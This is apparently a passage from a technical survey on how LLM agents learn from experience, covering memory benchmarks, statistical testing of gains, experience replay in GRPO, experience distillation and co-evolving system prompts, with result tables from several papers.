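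Jia and Li attribute the differences mostly to caution. A 15-token instruction to be careful reached 98%, and so did a script that always slowed down. A short list of distilled rules did as well in some runs, but none of its episodes counted as both safe and reasonably fast. A tester therefore also needs a measure on which a trivial strategy can't score well.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested memories on tasks that were not used to build them. It froze each memory and gave it to a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the average score for WebShop and success rates in percent for the other benchmarks. G-Memory stores insights together with condensed trajectories. Comparison with the raw-trajectory run shows what distillation adds.

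| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 45.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| Two similar raw trajectories | 73.1 | 38.4 | 22.6 | 69.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Memp | 76.1 | 44.5 | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 22.6 | 78.0 |

Memp improved the agent's score on ALFWorld by 24 points, but raw trajectories improved it by 21, so distillation added only three. On WebShop, Memp beat raw trajectories by six points, but the agent did best with no memory. Distilled memory therefore needs to be compared with both raw trajectories and no memory.

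These memories also more than tripled token use on ALFWorld, from about 76,000 per game without memory to between 235,000 and 260,000 with any of the four in the table, including the tokens used to build them. That many tokens would allow about three attempts without memory. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 52% of the time would succeed at least once in three tries in 89% of games.

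That estimate is too generous, because an agent fails some tasks however often it tries. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on WebArena. In eight tries at each task, it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved nearly all of them. The paper's memory system, which compares several attempts at each task and revises older lessons, raised the success rate of a single attempt to 72.9%.

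Generating eight answers helps only if the right one can be identified, and outside simulators like ALFWorld a model usually has to pick it. *Autogenesis* (2026) includes the judge's output in the token usage of its best-of-three control, but it matches the control on the number of attempts, not the number of tokens.

Reruns by other teams are another useful check. ReasoningBank reported gains of roughly five to eight points on WebArena. When Song and colleagues ran the official code with four newer models, they found gains of 0.2 to 1.5 points. They were promoting a competing method, but they gave ReasoningBank the correct outcomes while it built its memory, which should have helped it.

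### Frozen memories, growing memories and task order

A *frozen* memory stops changing before the final tasks begin, so those tasks can't affect one another and their order doesn't matter. The score estimates how well the stored lessons transfer. A *growing* memory keeps changing during the test, as it would in use. According to *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), the resulting scores measure adaptation over a sequence of tasks, not performance on independent trials.

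A memory is worth testing both on unseen tasks and along a stream of tasks, to see whether the agent keeps improving. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) runs these tests separately, building a memory from 200 ALFWorld tasks and 400 WebShop tasks for the test on unseen ones.

When an agent's memory grows from task to task, the order of the tasks can change which method performs best. Wei and colleagues ran three methods on the same tasks, once from easy to hard and once from hard to easy. ExpRecent gives the agent its latest experiences, ExpRAG gives it the most similar ones, and ReMem lets it prune and reorganize what it retrieved. The table gives success rates in percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

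| Method | ALFWorld, easy first | ALFWorld, hard first | ScienceWorld, easy first | ScienceWorld, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66 | 72 | 48 | 47 |
| ExpRAG | 77 | 87 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 91 | 94 | 63 | 68 |

On ScienceWorld, ExpRAG was 11 points behind ExpRecent when the easy tasks came first and 4 points ahead when the hard ones did. Wei and colleagues suggest that experience from harder tasks transfers better. Their other experiments use one fixed order, so some of the smaller differences may be due to that order. *RoutePrism* (2026) reports that the order in which a system builds its memory affects a model's answers even when the prompts are padded to exactly the same length. A tester should run several random orders and report the spread.

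An average success rate over the whole sequence can also hide a decline. Song and colleagues found that an agent which kept adding lessons without merging them improved at first, then did worse than an agent with no memory. Plotting both agents' success rates over time shows the decline.

### How large a gain has to be

Suppose an agent solves 70% of 128 tasks, a common test size in this field. The standard error of its success rate is

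$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{128}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 8 points either way for an agent that solves 70% of about 130 tasks. For the difference between two such agents tested on separate sets of tasks, the margin is about 11 points. Four times as many tasks would halve these margins. A tester would need about 1,250 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 70% to 75%. Many published gains are five points or less and come from 128 or 134 tasks.

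Repeating the same 128 tasks averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which tasks the benchmark contains. If the agent trains with its memory, the training also needs several runs with different random seeds.

Testing both agents on the same tasks and pairing their results takes fewer runs than adding tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which agent is better. The tester counts the tasks solved only with memory and those solved only without it, then applies the sign test already used on skill edits, which is called McNemar's test when used this way. In a made-up example, the agent solves 90 of 128 tasks without memory and 100 with it.

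| Newly solved | Newly broken | Gain in points | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.013 |
| 22 | 12 | 7.8 | 0.12 |

When two memories have similar net gains, the evidence can be much weaker for the one that broke more tasks. In Jia and Li's tests, the graph memory fixed 24 merging episodes and broke 9, and its gain remained significant after they corrected for testing several memories. The simpler memory fixed 34 and broke 18, and the evidence for its slightly larger gain was only marginal.

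Broken tasks also matter because users may have relied on the agent for them and because they show the designer which memory entries to inspect. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares paired runs of agents that do AI research and development. In one, GPT-5.5 had learned that a sorting method scored poorly and moved on. When the researchers erased that memory, its first attempt used that method again. In other runs, memory kept an agent on a design that a fresh start would have improved.

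A small p-value is evidence only about the particular memory tested. Jia and Li rebuilt each memory from ten separate sets of eight practice episodes. The driver did better with both memories than without memory in only one of the ten sets, the one that produced the gains above. On average, the memories lowered its success rate by about 20 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore build a system's memory several times from different tasks, especially when each memory comes from only a few episodes.

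### Benchmarks for agents that learn from experience

Wei and colleagues turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks and ran more than ten kinds of memory on them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem scored 92% on ALFWorld, compared with 51% for the same model without stored experience, and that gap is far too large to be chance. The test sets are small (134 games in ALFWorld, 90 in ScienceWorld, 60 planning puzzles and 30 questions for each year of AIME), so other results are less certain, such as ReMem's five-puzzle lead on the planning puzzles. In these tests, the agent also learns whether each answer was right before it updates its memory, information that a deployed agent often won't have.

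*EvoMemBench* (2026) covers tool use, web search and household tasks. It builds and tests each memory within a single dataset, so it measures transfer to new instances more than to new environments.

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent through 26 series of related office and personal tasks, 204 episodes in all, and clears its prompt between episodes. Each later task runs twice, once with access to what the agent saved and once without. Some episodes deliberately supply irrelevant notes, outdated facts or the wrong skill. In the agent program Hermes, access to saved experience raised the scores of seven models by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across agent programs using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, the effect ranged from −0.08 to +0.15. Xue and colleagues' modified version of Hermes gained 0.15 from saved experience, compared with 0.13 for the original. They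 don't count this as an overall improvement, because results varied from run to run by more than the difference between the two versions.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments into ladders of five levels, linked by shared tools, data and strategies. It also lists other benchmarks, such as MemoryArena, in which later subtasks depend on earlier ones, and StuLife, which follows an agent through a simulated university career.

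Most benchmarks still report only a final score. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, recommends also tracking how the store changes during a test. Results on SkillFlow-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, show that agents can use their stored skills often without benefiting much.

### When another model reads the memory

An operator may replace the model behind an agent and keep the old memory. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as both writers and readers of memory, which makes 49 pairs. The writer read a question and some retrieved passages, then wrote notes on the evidence without stating the answer. The reader answered the question from those notes.

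Readers scored higher with their own notes than with another model's, by 13.7 points on HotpotQA and 25.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a 100-point scale.

Yang and colleagues then trained two small models, one to standardize the notes and one to rephrase them for each reader. The differences shrank to nearly zero, and the average scores rose from 29.7 to 57.3 and from 38.8 to 75.1. But the test used only 34 questions from each dataset, and the notes were evidence about a single question, not lessons for later tasks. For stored lessons, the coding and screenwriting experiments gave opposite results.

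He et al. saw a similar weakness in memories of conversations. When they kept a memory fixed and changed the model that answered questions from it, many systems' scores changed more than those of plain search over the original text. After changing models, an operator should rerun the final tasks with the old memory, with no memory, and with a memory that the new model writes from the stored trajectories.

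## Replaying past successes or training on them instead

A memory can lose much of its value when an operator replaces the model that uses it. The operator can also train a model directly on the trajectories behind the memory, so the prompt doesn't have to include memories. Training can mix old attempts with new ones, or teach the model to act as though it had just read the old ones. Another option is to keep only one short set of instructions in the prompt and improve it while training the weights.

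### Why GRPO discards old attempts

Experience replay dates back to 1992 and became standard with DQN (2015), a program that learned Atari games by trial and error. DQN stored each step it took and trained on random samples of those steps. This works because DQN learns how good an action is in a given situation, and an old step is evidence of that regardless of which policy took it.

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so a stored attempt's advantage goes out of date as the model improves. If one of eight attempts at the tomato task succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. If seven of eight succeed some updates later, the same attempt would get only +0.38. Recomputing the advantage requires running a new group of attempts, which replay was meant to avoid.

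Throwing attempts away means running new ones, though, and Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReFlow* that running attempts can take about 80% of training time. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* argues that training only on fresh attempts is the wrong choice when attempts take a lot of compute to run. Even so, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, list several standard methods for learning from old data as largely unexplored for language models.

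### Adding old successes to each group

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) train the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen math model twice. After an ordinary run of reinforcement learning, the trained model writes 64 answers to each question, and the system stores the correct ones, requiring at least two per question. The second run starts from the original weights. For each question, the model writes $G = 16$ fresh answers, the system adds $M = 2$ randomly chosen stored ones, and GRPO computes the advantages over all 18.

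If rewards are simply 0 or 1, the two extra successes change the advantages as follows.

| Fresh successes out of 16 | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Success, RLEP | Failure, RLEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | +2.83 | −0.35 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.89 | −1.12 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The top row shows the main benefit, which is that the model can learn from the stored correct answers even when every fresh answer in the group is wrong. The second row shows a drawback, since a success the model has just found gets less credit when it shares the group with two old ones.

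RLEP raised accuracy from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. On AIME 2024 it matched the ordinary run's best score after 135 training steps instead of 380, but that comparison doesn't count the 400-step run that produced the stored answers. The AIME figures are each run's highest score during training, and with 30 problems a year, the 1.7-point gain on AIME 2024 is about half a problem, so the AMC gain is more convincing.

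Also storing wrong answers brought no measurable improvement. Zhang, Fu and colleagues suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be useful warnings.

### Text from an older policy

Training is *off-policy* when the attempts come from a different policy than the one being updated. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each old attempt by

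$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(\tau)}$$

where the two terms are the attempt's probabilities under the current policy and the one that produced it. If the old policy walked to the sink in 10% of attempts and the current one does so in 50%, such attempts are five times too rare in the store, and the weight of 5 makes up for it.

Because $\rho$ is a product over every token, the correction becomes unmanageable for a long text. If each of 30 tokens is 10% more likely than before, $\rho$ is about 17, and if each is 10% less likely, it is about 0.04. A few attempts would then dominate the update. GRPO therefore weights each token by its own ratio and clips that ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. This corrects only partly, because it ignores how likely the current policy is to produce the text before that token.

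Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how old the attempts can get. They made 1,024 updates on each batch of attempts, compared with about four in common set-ups. With the usual clip, accuracy levelled off early because the clip removed too much of the signal. With a clip of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to failed attempts. Once training has made an early token in a failed attempt almost impossible, the policy no longer reaches the situation in the rest of that attempt, but GRPO keeps training on it. Ignoring the text after the near-impossible tokens helped, but ignoring only the tokens themselves didn't. Their method drops the whole attempt. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models in math and cut training time by a factor of 1.5 on average.

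Limiting the age of replayed attempts is simpler. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep every fresh attempt in the batch and add half as many old ones. They favor old attempts with large positive or negative advantages, such as the single success in a group of eight, and delete attempts more than ten updates old. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five math benchmarks over three training runs.

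| Size of the Qwen3 model | GRPO | Old attempts drawn evenly from a common pool | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.4 |

Simple replay gave no consistent benefit. The best method's 1.7-point gain for the largest model is smaller than the 2.3-point spread between its runs, and a single run with an eight-billion-parameter model showed no gain. In a separate test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 16.6% when replayed attempts could be up to ten updates old. It was 15.3%, worse than with no replay, when they could be up to 60 updates old. Yoo and colleagues say they limit the bias from old attempts but don't remove it.

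### Replay for agents that act slowly

On an Android emulator, each step takes four or five seconds, and few episodes succeed early in training. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 phone tasks with a method called Successful Transition Replay. For each task, it stores the 50 latest individual steps from successful episodes. For each update, a training process combines 100 fresh steps with 50 stored ones.

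The SoLS training rule also treats successes and failures differently. A small layer added to the same model predicts, at each step, how well the rest of the episode will go. Steps that turn out better than predicted get a full update with importance weighting and no clipping. Steps that turn out worse are used for training only if the current policy is still close to the one that took them.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
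|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human demonstrations | 22.1 |
| PPO, fresh steps only | 28.3 |
| Replay, with full updates on failures | 32.1 |
| DigiRL, an earlier method, with replay | 38.8 |
| SoLS with replay | 51.3 |

Without replay, SoLS did about as well as DigiRL with replay, so replay added roughly 12 points. Restraining the updates on failures added 19. Together with the collapse that Tian, Xie and Wei found, this suggests that stale failures are more dangerous than stale successes.

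The stored steps can include mistakes, because every step of a successful episode is kept. The tomato episode, for example, would contribute its two failed cleaning commands as well as the walk to the sink. The final score may also be weak evidence of performance on new tasks, because the same benchmark was used for training and testing.

ReFlow uses replay mainly to keep the hardware busy. When fresh attempts arrive too slowly to fill a batch, the trainer fills the gap with attempts it has used before. Three settings limit the damage: replayed attempts make up at most half of the batch, they count half as much as fresh ones, and they must come from the current version of the weights or the one before. If $\lambda$ is the replayed share and $w$ the reduced weight, replay's influence on the update is

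$$\alpha = \frac{w\lambda}{1 - \lambda + w\lambda}$$

which is at most one third when both are 0.5.

Tian, Su and colleagues also give an argument for why a little replay should help. The expected error of the update is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^2 v_F + \alpha^2 v_R + \alpha^2 \Delta^2$$

where $v_F$ and $v_R$ are the random noise in the fresh and replayed parts and $\Delta$ is the bias from using an older policy. Suppose both kinds of noise equal 1. With no replay the bound is 1. If $\Delta^2$ is also 1, the best $\alpha$ is one third and the bound falls to 0.67. If $\Delta^2$ is 8, the best $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.9, so very stale data is hardly worth using. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two parts are unrelated, which is doubtful when the trainer has already learned from the replayed attempts.

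ReFlow processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as three other training systems, and 1.07 to 1.92 times as many on coding-agent tasks. These figures include replayed tokens, so the time to reach a given reward is a fairer measure. ReFlow was also faster by that measure, and its training rewards were similar to those of the other systems. When the same team replayed a fixed share of the previous step's attempts without these limits, learning slowed and the final model was worse.

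### How replay overfits

If every stored success at the tomato task comes from a kitchen with tomatoes on countertop 2, replay trains the agent to go to countertop 2. This is the same mistake as storing the memory entry "Tomatoes are on countertop 2", but it is harder to undo.

A store can also narrow over time. The agent has nothing to replay for phone tasks it has never solved, so all the replayed steps come from tasks it can already do. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that their method may settle too early on a mediocre strategy if a lucky success gets full credit. Yoo and colleagues use a buffer that keeps recycling attempts of similar difficulty, and they don't test a remedy.

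*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes a less obvious cause. On a set of geometry problems, the number of new groups entering the buffer fell sharply during training, even though the model still got many answers wrong. The reward included points for correct formatting, so the system counted wrong but well-formatted answers as successes. This led it to class many mixed groups as all-success and keep them out of the buffer. A designer who uses replay therefore needs to log which tasks supply the stored attempts and define success by the result alone.

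RLEP draws the same number of stored successes for every task, which helps prevent a few easy tasks from dominating the replayed data. This doesn't help when a task's stored successes all rely on the same accident.

### Learning in the prompt, then training the weights

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, let an agent attempt a task several times with its earlier attempts in the prompt. They then train what the agent learned into its weights, a step they call *Experience Distillation*. Distillation here means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, not writing short advice. Both start as the same model, but only the teacher is given the past attempts.

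At each step of a recorded episode, the teacher reads the episode so far plus a condensed record of all the attempts, and decides what to do next. The student learns to produce that decision from the episode so far. In the tomato episode, the recorded action at step 3 is a failed cleaning command at the countertop. The condensed record shows how the episode went, so the teacher would choose "go to sinkbasin 1" instead, and the student learns to make the same choice without the condensed record. This stage doesn't run the teacher's decisions in the game, so it needs no new attempts.

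The table shows results on 749 software tasks (percent solved) and six text adventure games (scores out of 100).

| Method | Software tasks | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the past attempts themselves | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO for software, GRPO for games) | 17.7 | 29.9 |

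PPO used 9.6 times as many attempts as Experience Distillation, and GRPO used 57.2 times as many. Copying the recorded attempts failed because they consist mostly of the agent's own mistakes. Fine-tuning worked well on ALFWorld, where the solutions came from a scripted expert.

The comparison favors the new method because Gou and colleagues took each reinforcement-learning run's best result but counted every attempt in the run, including those made after that result. They also counted only attempts, which leaves out the tokens the teacher generates. On the software tasks, the student kept 64.8% of the gain when the teacher generated 2.8 times as many tokens as the recorded attempts contained, and 31.8% when it generated 0.17 times as many.

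More importantly, these scores come from tasks the agent had practiced. On 494 other software tasks, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, and the gain was about as large in code repositories the agent had never seen. The gain on these other tasks was about four points, compared with 46 on the practiced ones, so most of what the model learned in training was specific to the practiced tasks.

The student also kept far more of the gain when the teacher chose the actions during training. It kept 96.7% on one game and 98.4% on another, compared with 9.1% and 0.4% when the student acted and the teacher only scored its words. Gou and colleagues suggest that a student without the experience rarely tries the good actions, so the teacher rarely gets to score them highly. OPID, the skill-internalization method that scores the agent's own words, may face the same limit on tasks the agent can't yet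 do, although it also learns from rewards.

### Evolving the system prompt alongside the weights

A *system prompt* is a fixed set of instructions that the model reads before every task. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, improve the system prompt and the weights together, in a method called E-SPL. It keeps a growing family of prompts and uses three at a time:

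1. For each of ten problems, the model makes five attempts under each of the three prompts.
2. The weights update on all the attempts. The method compares each attempt only with the others under the same prompt, so a better prompt doesn't earn its attempts extra credit.
3. The system ranks the three prompts by their results and updates a running rating for each, as in a chess league. Ratings rely on rankings because raw scores also rise as the weights improve.
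4. A fixed copy of the original model studies the problems on which the best prompt produced both successes and failures. It proposes at most two edits per problem and combines them into a new prompt. Each principle should be no longer than 32 words.

Occasionally the system also combines the strengths of several prompts into one prompt. The written comparison of successes and failures resembles Training-Free GRPO, which does not update the model's weights.

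Training both parts did better than training either one. The model was DeepSeek-v3.1 for math and gpt-oss-120b for questions that need a search engine.

| Test | Prompts only (%) | Weights only (%) | E-SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search questions | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

On AIME 2025, E-SPL scored 60.6% and reinforcement learning alone scored 56.3%. The BeyondAIME result is the strongest evidence, because the test problems are harder than the training ones and the gain held over three training runs. Most other results come from single runs, and a 4.4-point lead on the 64 search questions is only about three questions. Extra computing doesn't explain the gains, since tripling the number of GRPO's attempts raised its score by only about a relative 1%.

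E-SPL worked better when a fixed copy of the model wrote the edits than when the model being trained did. Complementary RL, however, reports a pilot study in which advice fell behind the agent, and attributes this to the fixed writer. The results are compatible if training on a task makes a model worse at reflecting on it, as RetroAgent found.

The prompts visibly overfit. One learned principle gives a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For four consecutive whole numbers it gives 12, but their product is always divisible by 24. Zhang, Chen and Stadie print a corrected version that states the formula as a lower bound. Another principle covers one narrow type of counting problem and takes up space in the prompt on every other task. Using three prompts at once should stop the weights from depending on any one wording, but the model may still come to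 depend on having such a prompt.

### Choosing between them

A memory is the better choice when facts or tools change, when the operator can't train the model, or when someone has to check what the agent has learned. Replay is a good choice when the designer is already training the weights and either attempts are slow or successes are rare. It needs a reliable success signal and recent attempts.

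Experience Distillation makes sense when real attempts are much harder to get than compute and the agent will meet the same tasks again. An evolved system prompt suits a capable model whose tasks share a few general rules. It has no retrieval step that could pick the wrong entry, but it can't hold hundreds of special cases.

Several of these approaches can use stored trajectories, but old trajectories suit Experience Distillation better than GRPO's replay, where age does the most harm.

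| Approach | What it keeps | Cost at run time | Can a person inspect and edit it? | How it overfits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Entries or trajectories outside the weights | Retrieval, and prompt space for each entry | Yes, entry by entry | Entries hold only for the tasks they came from, or the policy comes to need them |
| Replay | Old attempts, during training only | None | The stored attempts, but not what the weights learned from them | The weights repeat the habits of a few old successes |
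| Training experience into the weights | Changed weights | None | Only the training data | The agent learns the practiced tasks much better than new ones |
| Prompt evolution | One set of instructions, plus changed weights | The same prompt space on every task | The instructions, but not the weights | Rules lose their exceptions, and the policy may come to need the prompt |
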